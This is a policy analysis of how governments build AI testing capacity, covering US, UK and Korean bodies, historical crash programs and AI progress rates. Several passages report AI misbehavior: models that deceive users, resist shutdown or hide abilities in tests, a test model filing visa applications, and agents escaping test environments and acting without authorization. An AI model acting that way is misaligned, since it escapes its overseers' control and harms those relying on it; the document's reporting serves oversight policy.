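South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It permits the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists tasks for it, such as analyzing risks and researching ways to evaluate AI. The institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act, so legislating did not delay its start. The act gives the institute a recognized mission but leaves the minister freer to neglect it than a requirement to operate it would.

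The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model, a power that neither the Korean law nor H.R. 9363 grants. But the office was still short of technical staff when it gained that power in August 2026.

### Would a law have prevented the American reversals?

Transformer argued that a law would help protect the American center from political influence and from abolition by a hostile administration. A law would make abolition harder, because a president could no longer close the center by order and repealing the law would take an act of Congress. The protection would be weaker in the UK, where a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law, though only after a public debate.

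No administration has tried to abolish the center. Its problems in 2026 were the removal of a director, a months-long vacancy and a halt to most of its published assessments. H.R. 9363 would have done little about any of them. It gives the director no set term and no protection from dismissal. It requires the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months of enactment but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. It leaves publication to the director, who might hesitate to defy officials with the power to dismiss them.

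A stronger law could address these problems with three provisions that the committee's bill lacks. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set period, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. It could also require the administration to tell Congress whenever it withheld a report.

Transformer suggested that researchers who doubt the center will exist in three years might be more willing to join if it had a legal basis. The effect is probably modest, since the British institute has hired more than 100 technical staff without one, though with a larger budget and higher status in government.

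### The costs of legislating

Legislation has been slow in both countries. The British institute still had no statutory basis more than two years after Labour made its plan, and the American center still has none about as long after a Senate committee first approved a bill. Both governments have kept testing models in the meantime.

A law can also lock in a list of dangers that soon becomes incomplete. The text Obernolte took to the House Science Committee listed cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the center to assess, but did not specifically mention AI that carries out AI research. The committee added this through its *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Representative George Whitesides had drafted the night before the meeting. This change took one more vote while the bill was in committee, but the same change to an existing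 law could take years.

The bill reduced this problem by leaving some decisions to the center. Its director could update the definition of the AI systems it covers and evaluate any other "relevant" system. This flexibility helps testers keep up with new models, but it also gives a future director more room to neglect subjects they dislike.

H.R. 9363 places no requirements on developers, so they would have little reason to resent it. Compulsory testing is more likely to damage their relations with the testers, and companies might then send only what the law requires and have their lawyers answer the testers' questions. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena. But the companies may not accept a government agency's power to hold back their products.

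Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the compulsory review on time, so the review would still depend on having enough testers.

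## AI units in intelligence and defense agencies

Security agencies can sometimes begin testing AI sooner than a new civilian unit because they already have staff with security clearances, computers with no connection to the public internet, and budgets they can use to start work. They also have information that testers need and companies lack. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister told the cyber industry that it could not replicate the government's classified intelligence, but admitted that the government could not match the industry's speed or engineering talent.

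Politicians of different parties tend to support defense and intelligence work, so a unit inside one of these agencies has a better chance of surviving an election. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but in June 2026 he gave new work to an AI center that the National Security Agency (NSA) had opened under Biden.

These advantages have limits. Most cleared staff are not AI researchers, and researchers from companies have to wait for clearances like anyone else. An agency can't use an isolated computer to test a model that stays on its developer's servers unless the developer agrees to install a copy. That became less of an obstacle in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced that eight leading AI companies would deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

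### The main American units

It is unclear how many people work on testing models in any of these units.

| Unit | Started | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office | December 2021 | Supplying AI and data systems to the armed forces |
| NSA's AI Security Center | September 2023 | Protecting AI systems and countering threats that involve AI |
| Energy Department's nuclear testing | By April 2024 | Checking whether models reveal knowledge useful for nuclear weapons |
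| TRAINS Taskforce | November 2024 | Coordinating national security tests across agencies |

The NSA announced its AI Security Center about five weeks before Vice-President Harris announced the AI Safety Institute. At first the center worked more on protecting AI systems from attack than on measuring what new models could do. In April 2024 the center and agencies from Britain and other allies published advice on deploying AI securely. Its role grew after Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, says the memorandum directs the NSA, through this center, and three other parts of government to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

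The Energy Department's testers work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 they began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top secret environment to see whether it would reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear bomb. A civilian unit could not easily do this, because its staff would not know which details are secret and could not legally keep them. Some of the work became public. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic developed a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and Anthropic said the filter was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

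The US AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. This arrangement let the institute consult experts with security clearances without employing them, and let developers deal with one civilian contact. The group survived the change of president and was still part of the center's testing agreements in May 2026.

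The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office dates from December 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026. It mainly buys and deploys AI, including the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. In July the department awarded a contractor an $821 million task order for work on another of the office's systems, the War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order is about 82 times what Congress gives the civilian testing center in a year, but it pays for things like data operations and service desk support, so it is little evidence of the Pentagon's ability to test frontier models.

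### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's order of 2 June gave most of its testing work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These were the main tasks, apart from instructions to defend military and other national security systems:

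| Lead agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes | 2 July |
| CISA | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack | 1 August |
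| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 1 August |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |

The framework applies to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The order leaves the agencies to set the threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and help the government choose those partners. Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

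Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory license or permit. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The Service suggested Congress consider how this affected companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer might share models more readily to avoid such controls, or less readily if it feared that a test result would lead to them.

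The order does not mention the US center. It requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, on the measuring process and the framework. But it does not name Commerce among the officials to be consulted when the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. The center kept its agreements with developers, its work on chemical and biological risks and its studies of Chinese models. It also kept testing hacking abilities, so a developer could now face similar tests from two government bodies. Within about a week of the order, officials had reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings, so most of them stayed secret.

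### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been director of national intelligence for two months. He leads the force with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, the force must review the risks of AI and how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend improvements that need no new legal authority.

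The force adopted this charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that this started the 120-day term, which would therefore end on 12 February 2027. The White House can extend the work or transfer it to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

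At the meeting, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed in September. Michael took on a reporting system that should give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI companies. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws. By November it was discussing how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The federal law under which much cyber information was already shared was due to expire a month later.

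The force left testing to others because, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted, it is not a research laboratory. The US center would be an obvious source of evidence, but none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The center's best connection is probably Cairncross, who already helps manage it.

### How Britain combined civilian and security expertise

Britain kept its main testing team, the AI Security Institute, civilian and connected it to the security agencies. In November 2024 ministers launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) with an initial £8.22 million. Its partners include the institute, GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and several universities. They study how to protect AI systems from attack and how hostile states might use AI against Britain. Vallance (2025) told Parliament in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*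 that the institute, LASR and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, coordinate their work where they share objectives.

The institute also works directly with defense scientists. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a Commons committee that the two groups jointly assess scientific abilities of AI that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any source.

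Senior staff have moved between intelligence agencies and civilian AI testing. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run the institute in August 2025 and returned about a year later. A director with his background knows who in government holds the relevant secrets and can discuss those secrets with them. His return gave GCHQ an official who had run a civilian testing program.

The "Zero Energy" hacking test is one example of this arrangement. The institute ran and published the test, while the NCSC advised on the design and acted on the results. In the US, by contrast, the June order gave the lead to security agencies and limited NIST to a consulting role.

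In its October 2026 Budget, the government added more security bodies. Professional Security listed £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre at the NCSC, to help the country find weaknesses in its computer systems. It also listed £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. It is unclear where in government this unit will sit or when it will open. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reported that the NCSC and the institute were already helping to develop responses to such incidents. In a speech at Imperial College London, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at how to contain these incidents and support the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*.

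The British arrangement also has drawbacks. The institute, LASR, the NCSC and the new unit will all need people who understand both AI agents and hacking, and few people do. After an incident, several bodies could also try to lead the response, or each could wait for another to act.

### Is the security route faster and more durable?

The June order is some evidence that security agencies can move quickly. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August, two to three months after Trump signed the order, whereas the US center needed 302 days from its announcement to its first agreements with developers. But the security agencies had an easier task, because by 2026 the largest developers had worked with government testers for years, partly as a result of the center's negotiations. A framework, like an agreement, is also only a promise of access. The measuring process was also due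 on 1 August, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell when it produced its first usable result.

The order relies on money that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027. Without new money, agencies have to take staff from existing work to carry out new tasks.

The NSA and the Pentagon are very likely to outlast any administration, but their AI units are less certain to keep the same leaders or priorities. The head of the Pentagon's AI office left for a missile defense program, and Cameron Stanley replaced him in January 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, the most prominent of the security bodies, has a term of only four months. A security agency probably gives an AI unit more protection against abolition, but not necessarily against a change of direction. The civilian center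 has also survived a change of president, though with less freedom to publish.

### Misuse by adversaries and faults in American models

Intelligence and defense agencies exist mainly to deal with hostile people and states, so they tend to ask what an adversary could do with a model. The June order's threshold, for example, depends only on hacking abilities, so a model could fall below it and still deceive its users or resist being shut down. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside threats.

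The Justice Department's new AI task force has a similar focus. Its founding memorandum of 13 October lists misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors need someone to charge, and it may be hard to say who committed a crime when a model did something nobody intended.

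Security agencies have also paid attention to faults in the models themselves. The Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its report will cover control of models. Trump's June memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt only AI systems designed to be reliable and controllable. In Britain, the NCSC called models' unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive behavior a serious reminder of the risks. Agencies that protect computer networks have to care about escaped AI agents as well as human hackers, because both do much the same damage when they break into a company.

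Intelligence and defense agencies are less likely to look for faults that have not yet hurt anyone. A model that hides its abilities during a test, or one that might soon improve AI without human help, leaves no damaged network to investigate. The agencies also want to use the models, and the June memorandum directs them to make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. Their testers may therefore feel pressure not to delay a system that commanders are waiting for. However, a military buyer has a strong reason to find out whether a system will fail in combat.

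### The cost of secrecy

Other scientists cannot repeat a secret test or find mistakes in it. The British institute published the technical faults in its "Zero Energy" range, so readers can give the result less weight. A classified test with the same faults could lead a minister to overestimate a model, and nobody outside the agency could correct the error. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether a unit has competent testers.

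Agencies can withhold more information than security requires. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon renamed its AI office and then cut the leadership page on the office's website to two people. Spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former official, argued that the military, Congress and companies need to know who is responsible for such a system. The website had previously listed more of the office's leaders, so it is hard to see what danger the Pentagon was avoiding by removing them.

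Some tests cannot safely be done in public. A reader could learn which details matter from a good set of questions about nuclear weapons, and publishing the correct answers would be more dangerous still. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack before the company fixed the flaw. An attacker could even use a list of the models that do best on such tests to choose one.

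Tests can also do damage. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, AI agents from several companies escaped from test environments in 2026, in multiple cases while a private firm, Irregular, was evaluating them. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Such escapes would have been much harder from a network with no internet connection.

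This is a strong reason to run dangerous tests on secure systems, but a weaker reason to hide all the results. A government can keep the questions, the successful attacks and the model inside a classified network and still publish the model's name, an overall score, the conditions of the test and its known weaknesses. For nuclear risks, even a score may reveal too much, so an outside panel with security clearances could check the work instead. In his June letter asking for the center's findings to be published, Senator Budd also warned that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology.

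Concentrating the work in secret agencies creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. An agency that stores advanced models and a record of how to misuse them would be an especially valuable target.

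## Earlier cases of governments building technical capacity fast

American security agencies could take on AI testing quickly in 2026 because they already had staff and budgets. Governments that built technical capacity fast in earlier decades had similar advantages and mostly moved existing experts onto a new problem instead of training new ones.

British officials had some of these cases in mind. Ministers modelled their 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth praised his director, Ollie Ilott, in the AI taskforce's first progress report for his "General Groves" energy, after the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project. Two months later, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's paper on the AI Safety Institute.

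### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush gave President Roosevelt a one-page plan for civilian scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt approved it, and the National Defense Research Committee began that month with eight members and no other staff. A year later, Roosevelt expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD worked, but warns that much of the evidence comes from participants who had their own policy aims.

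Bush's committee decided to pay universities and companies for research rather than do it itself. It spent its first summer surveying universities to find out who could do what. It could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, so researchers often started weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contracts were short and named a problem to study without dictating the method. The money came from the president's discretionary budget for the first year and then from Congress.

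Radar became the committee's largest program. American scientists understood the theory of microwave radar but lacked a powerful enough source of microwaves. In September 1940 a British mission brought them one, the cavity magnetron. The committee approved a laboratory at MIT on 25 October, and about 20 scientists started work there on 10 November. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on some of the staff, the organizers had recruited the core team at a physics conference on the MIT campus that autumn.

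By early January 1941, about ten weeks after the committee's approval, the team had a working radar on the roof of an MIT building. Most of the recruits were physicists who had never worked on radar, though many had used related techniques in particle accelerators. The team had three specific goals: a radar for night fighters, another for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system.

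The laboratory had almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics. Fewer than 1,200 were scientists and engineers, so the technical team grew by about 20 people a month, roughly ten times as fast as the British AI institute grew between May 2024 and November 2026. At its peak the laboratory spent close to $4 million a month.

The rooftop radar was still far from a useful weapon. The laboratory had to test it in aircraft, and manufacturers needed much more help with production than expected. Lincoln Laboratory credits airborne radar with turning the fight against German submarines in the Allies' favor. The submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943. Better escorts and codebreaking also helped, and Lincoln Laboratory is describing its own predecessor. Even on this favorable account, the clearest effect came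 almost three years after the first working set.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic program began slowly. In 1939, at the urging of the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Two years later the program still consisted of contracts worth a few hundred thousand dollars. The leaders of Bush's committee disagreed about whether fission had any military use, so they asked physicists not closely involved in the work to review it. The reviewers recommended a much stronger effort but expected it to take years.

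Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead in October 1941. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so OSRD pursued five at once, and its scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before any was proven. On 2 December 1942, about 14 months after Roosevelt's decision, physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Their experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

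The Army took over the work on 1 May 1943. General Leslie Groves turned OSRD's research groups into an engineering and production effort and brought in companies to run the production sites. The first bomb test followed on 16 July 1945. OSRD's fission contracts had been worth $19 million, while the whole project cost about $2 billion. At its peak it employed well over 100,000 people, most of them building and running plants.

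The Manhattan Project had a very clear goal, and a test could show whether it had been met. But the project's usual dates, 1942 to 1945, make it look faster than it was because they leave out about three years of earlier research.

### NASA

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Congress passed a law creating NASA the following July, and the agency opened on 1 October 1958. NASA took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied aircraft since 1915 and had about 8,000 staff and several large laboratories. Bush had chaired this committee, and it was probably a model for his wartime organization.

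NASA launched its first spacecraft ten days after opening, but the Air Force had started the project. NASA later took over other military teams and relied heavily on companies to build its rockets and spacecraft. Its mission was broad until May 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA did so in July 1969.

Congress created NASA less than ten months after Sputnik, so passing a law need not take years. The American AI center still had no law of its own three years after its founding. Legislators could create NASA faster because they could build on an existing agency's staff and buildings.

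### The Vaccine Taskforce and Operation Warp Speed

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it doubted that the civil service alone knew enough to secure vaccines quickly, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Its chair started in May and reported to the prime minister. By December it had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service. It found some of these outsiders through introductions from industry advisers and hired others through consultancies.

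The taskforce chose and bought vaccines that others were developing. Officials began with about 190 candidates, ruled out those that could not start clinical trials in 2020, and negotiated with six companies. The government signed its first contract in August, with AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford. By 8 December it had five contracts for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before knowing whether any of the vaccines would work. The regulator approved the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, between seven and eight months after the taskforce began.

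Ministers kept the usual spending controls but made them faster. The business department's investment committee decided on proposals in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks, though every proposal still needed a full business case. The Treasury raised the department's limit for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, but only in September, after the first vaccine contract. A new panel of four ministers approved all the vaccine contracts, and having them decide together probably saved more time than the higher limit did.

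The department expected to spend £91 million on running the Vaccine Taskforce up to 2022–23, out of a total of £6.2 billion that was mostly for purchases. The AI task force's initial £100 million was therefore enough for an organization of similar size, but it came without billions of pounds for purchases. The National Audit Office's *The roll-out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England* credited the Vaccine Taskforce with a clear strategy and reported that it had secured over 340 million doses from six suppliers by the end of October 2021.

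The United States started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 with almost $10 billion, and its regulator authorized a first vaccine on 11 December. Gross and Sampat note that the Manhattan Project explicitly inspired the program. Officials coordinated the choice of technologies, ran trials in parallel and paid for production capacity before they knew which vaccines would succeed. In both countries, universities and companies did the scientific work and could draw on years of research into related vaccines.

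| Case | What already existed | First result | Time taken | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | University physicists and a British microwave source | Working radar on a roof | About 10 weeks from approval | Almost 3,900 at its peak | About $100 million in total |
| Manhattan Project | Two years of small research contracts | Controlled chain reaction | About 14 months from Roosevelt's decision | Well over 100,000 at its peak | About $2 billion in total |
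| NASA | A national aeronautics agency | First launch | About 12 months from Sputnik | About 8,000 at opening | About $100 million a year inherited |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Vaccine projects at companies and universities | First approved vaccine | 7 to 8 months from its creation | 202 in December 2020 | £91 million to run, £6.2 billion in total |

The British AI task force took about 13 months to publish its first results from regular testing, which does not look slow compared with these cases. But its task was easier than achieving a nuclear chain reaction, and the starting points in the table differ too much for a strict comparison.

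### Slower and failed cases

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology, and the office began work in early 1974. In its later years it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year, and it drew on outside experts for its studies. These were often thorough, but many took more than a year, and critics complained that they arrived too late to affect votes.

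In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, and it closed. Congress never repealed the law that created it. A statute of the kind proposed for the American AI center would therefore protect the center from a hostile president, but Congress could still close it by ending its funding.

The Department of Homeland Security took almost seven years to use a hiring power it already had. In December 2014, Congress let the department set its own hiring and pay rules for cybersecurity staff. The department was short of experts, but it first had to design a new personnel system, which it opened in November 2021.

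The successful programs also had failures. OSRD backed a large effort to synthesize penicillin, and some scientists promised results within months. The chemistry proved too hard, and OSRD ended the work once companies could grow enough natural penicillin from mold. The program had money, urgency and leading chemists, so these do not guarantee a result when the science isn't ready.

In May 2020 the British government announced £93 million to expand a vaccine manufacturing center and finish it a year early, in summer 2021. By August it expected the center to be fully operational only in early 2022, two or three months ahead of the original schedule. Money and political attention can speed up contracts and hiring, but they may have less effect on construction.

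### Did emergencies and existing experts make the difference?

All four fast programs relied on people who already had most of the necessary skills. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. NASA inherited its first staff, and the Vaccine Taskforce recruited people who knew the drug industry.

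As the draft took male technicians, the Radiation Laboratory recruited and trained women, who made up more than a third of its workforce by 1945. Its scientists also taught manufacturers' engineers how to build radar. Gross and Sampat think the war gave the United States a generation of more experienced researchers and research managers. But most of this training happened after the work had begun, so the first results did not depend on it.

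The evidence that building capacity quickly requires emergency powers is weaker. OSRD began in peacetime, NASA came from an ordinary act of Congress, and the Vaccine Taskforce kept most of the normal spending rules. Each program had a head of government or a legislature that thought delay was dangerous, and officials who could commit money quickly. The uranium committee had good physicists and the president's support from 1939, but it stayed small until its backers were convinced that a bomb was possible.

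Moving experts also disrupts other research. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists this among the main tradeoffs of a crisis program. Physicists who worked on radar, for example, had to leave other projects unfinished. Governments could accept that for a few years, particularly when everyone expected the crisis work to end.

Four successes and a few slower cases are not enough to prove a rule. Historians write more about crash programs that worked than about those that ended with little notice, so these cases may leave out governments that redirected experts in a hurry and achieved little.

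### How AI testing differs

The British AI task force followed the usual pattern by hiring people who already worked on AI at companies, universities and non-profits. But ministers had not declared an emergency, and most of the harms they feared had not yet happened. In the Second World War nearly every American scientist had friends or relatives in the armed forces, which made it much easier to ask scientists to change jobs. Hogarth could also appeal to a sense of mission, but his candidates could reasonably believe they would do more for safety inside an AI company.

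The companies being tested employ many of the best AI experts, so governments depend on them. OSRD also depended on companies and had to bargain with them even in wartime. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents. Several companies refused to sign, so OSRD offered new terms that usually gave the company the first right to a patent and the government a free license for military use. But OSRD wanted these companies to succeed, whereas an AI tester looks for faults that could embarrass a company or delay its product.

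The Vaccine Taskforce was in a similar position to OSRD, and its managers needed to stop staff from favoring particular suppliers. By December 2020, 38 of its people had registered at least one conflict of interest, and managers received the register every week. AI testing units have to guard against similar conflicts.

Ministers may also have chosen the wrong part of the vaccine program as their model. The Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines, and companies had good reason to cooperate with a customer spending billions. The medicines regulator, a separate body that existed before the pandemic, decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective. The AI task force did work closer to the regulator's, but it had neither the regulator's power to refuse approval nor the Vaccine Taskforce's money.

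OSRD's malaria program may be a closer parallel to voluntary AI testing. More than 100 companies and institutions contributed information on possible drugs, and many of the companies had no formal contract. OSRD's medical branch supported tests of over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. To get companies to take part, it let them submit information in confidence. The program's head wanted to protect the companies' interests, while Bush wanted them to share more. American lawmakers faced a similar choice when they wrote confidentiality rules for the AI center in 2026.

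The malaria program's most useful wartime result came from testing an old drug. Soldiers disliked atabrine, a prewar treatment, because of its side effects. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective. Commanders made troops take it, and malaria fell sharply by 1944. Chloroquine, a better drug that came out of the program, arrived too late for the war. Good testing can be valuable even when the testers invent nothing. However, atabrine stayed the same after the tests, whereas a developer can change an AI model a few weeks after it is tested.

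One OSRD laboratory, at Harvard, had about 800 staff at its peak and worked on detecting and jamming enemy radar, which the enemy could change. This was closer to AI testing than building a bomb was, because the laboratory could never finish the job while its opponent kept working. But enemy radar could not become a hundred times more capable within a year, and the scientists could usually assume that a captured set would behave the same way each time they switched it on.

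AI testers also lack a single product that would mark success. The UK Health Security Agency estimated that vaccines had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). DSIT gave the AI Safety Institute the mission of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. No one can count the surprises that good warnings prevented, so the institute has a harder time showing that it deserves more money.

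This makes the Manhattan Project a poor model for AI testing, though people mention it most often. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD as a whole is sometimes a better guide for modern problems, because it worked on dozens of problems at once for several users. They think the American response to COVID-19 focused too narrowly on vaccines and needed a body with a similarly broad view. An AI testing unit also has to study several dangers at once, from hacking to biological threats, and pass its findings to different parts of government.

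OSRD's scientists expected their work to be temporary, an advantage that is harder to copy. The Radiation Laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, and most of its staff returned to universities. DSIT, by contrast, planned in 2023 to fund the AI Safety Institute for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. A permanent institute has to keep recruiting long after any sense of emergency has faded.

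## Whether state capacity can keep pace with AI progress

AI models keep improving while a government sets up a unit to test them. If a measure of their ability doubles every *d* months and the unit takes *L* months to produce its first usable result, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. Twelve months is a fair estimate of *L* for a quick government, since the British task force took about 13 months to publish its first results from regular testing.

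The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The non-profit METR estimates it mainly from software tasks. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 (METR, 2026).

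Britain's AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, at an 80 percent success rate. Including Claude Mythos Preview shortened it to four months. METR published another update, with much longer tasks, in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months.

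| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026, as reported | 10 times |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, for models since 2024 | 17 times |

The results vary so much because halving the doubling time squares the growth. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, models' time horizons would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Progress may already be speeding up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because the AI was helping with the research. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted much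 of the evidence. The study relied on test scores rather than time horizons, so the factor of 64 is only an illustration.

The formula uses an average pace, but progress is much faster in some years than in others. When ministers funded the British task force in April 2023, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the month of the institute's first regular results, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted growth of 3.6 times, so the British testers started when progress was fairly slow.

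A country that started in August 2025 would have been less lucky. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes at that point. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is roughly 11 times as long. METR used different sets of tasks for these two models, so the comparison is rough.

### How fast the governments' resources grew

The same arithmetic gives doubling times for the staff and budgets described in earlier sections.

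| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| UK technical staff | 1 in April 2023 to 23 in early 2024 | About 2 months |
| UK technical staff | 30 in May 2024 to 90 in August 2025 | About 9.5 months |
| UK technical staff | 90 in August 2025 to 100 in November 2026 | About 8 years |
| UK budget, original plan | £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27 | None (a cut) |
| UK budget, with the October 2026 money | £66 million in 2025/26 to about £100 million in 2027/28 | About 3.3 years |
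| US budget | $10 million a year, 2024 to 2026 | None (flat) |
| US budget request | $11 million in 2026 to $28 million in 2027 | About 9 months |

British hiring outpaced AI progress only in the first year, when the task force was growing from a single researcher. The data may exaggerate the latest slowdown because the count of 100 is a minimum. If the institute had 150 technical staff in November 2026, the doubling time since August 2025 would be about 20 months instead of eight years, which is still much longer than any of the estimates for AI.

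The budget figures are also uncertain. The row with the October 2026 money assumes that the government will spread the additional £120 million over three years, starting in 2027/28, and the American increase is still only a request.

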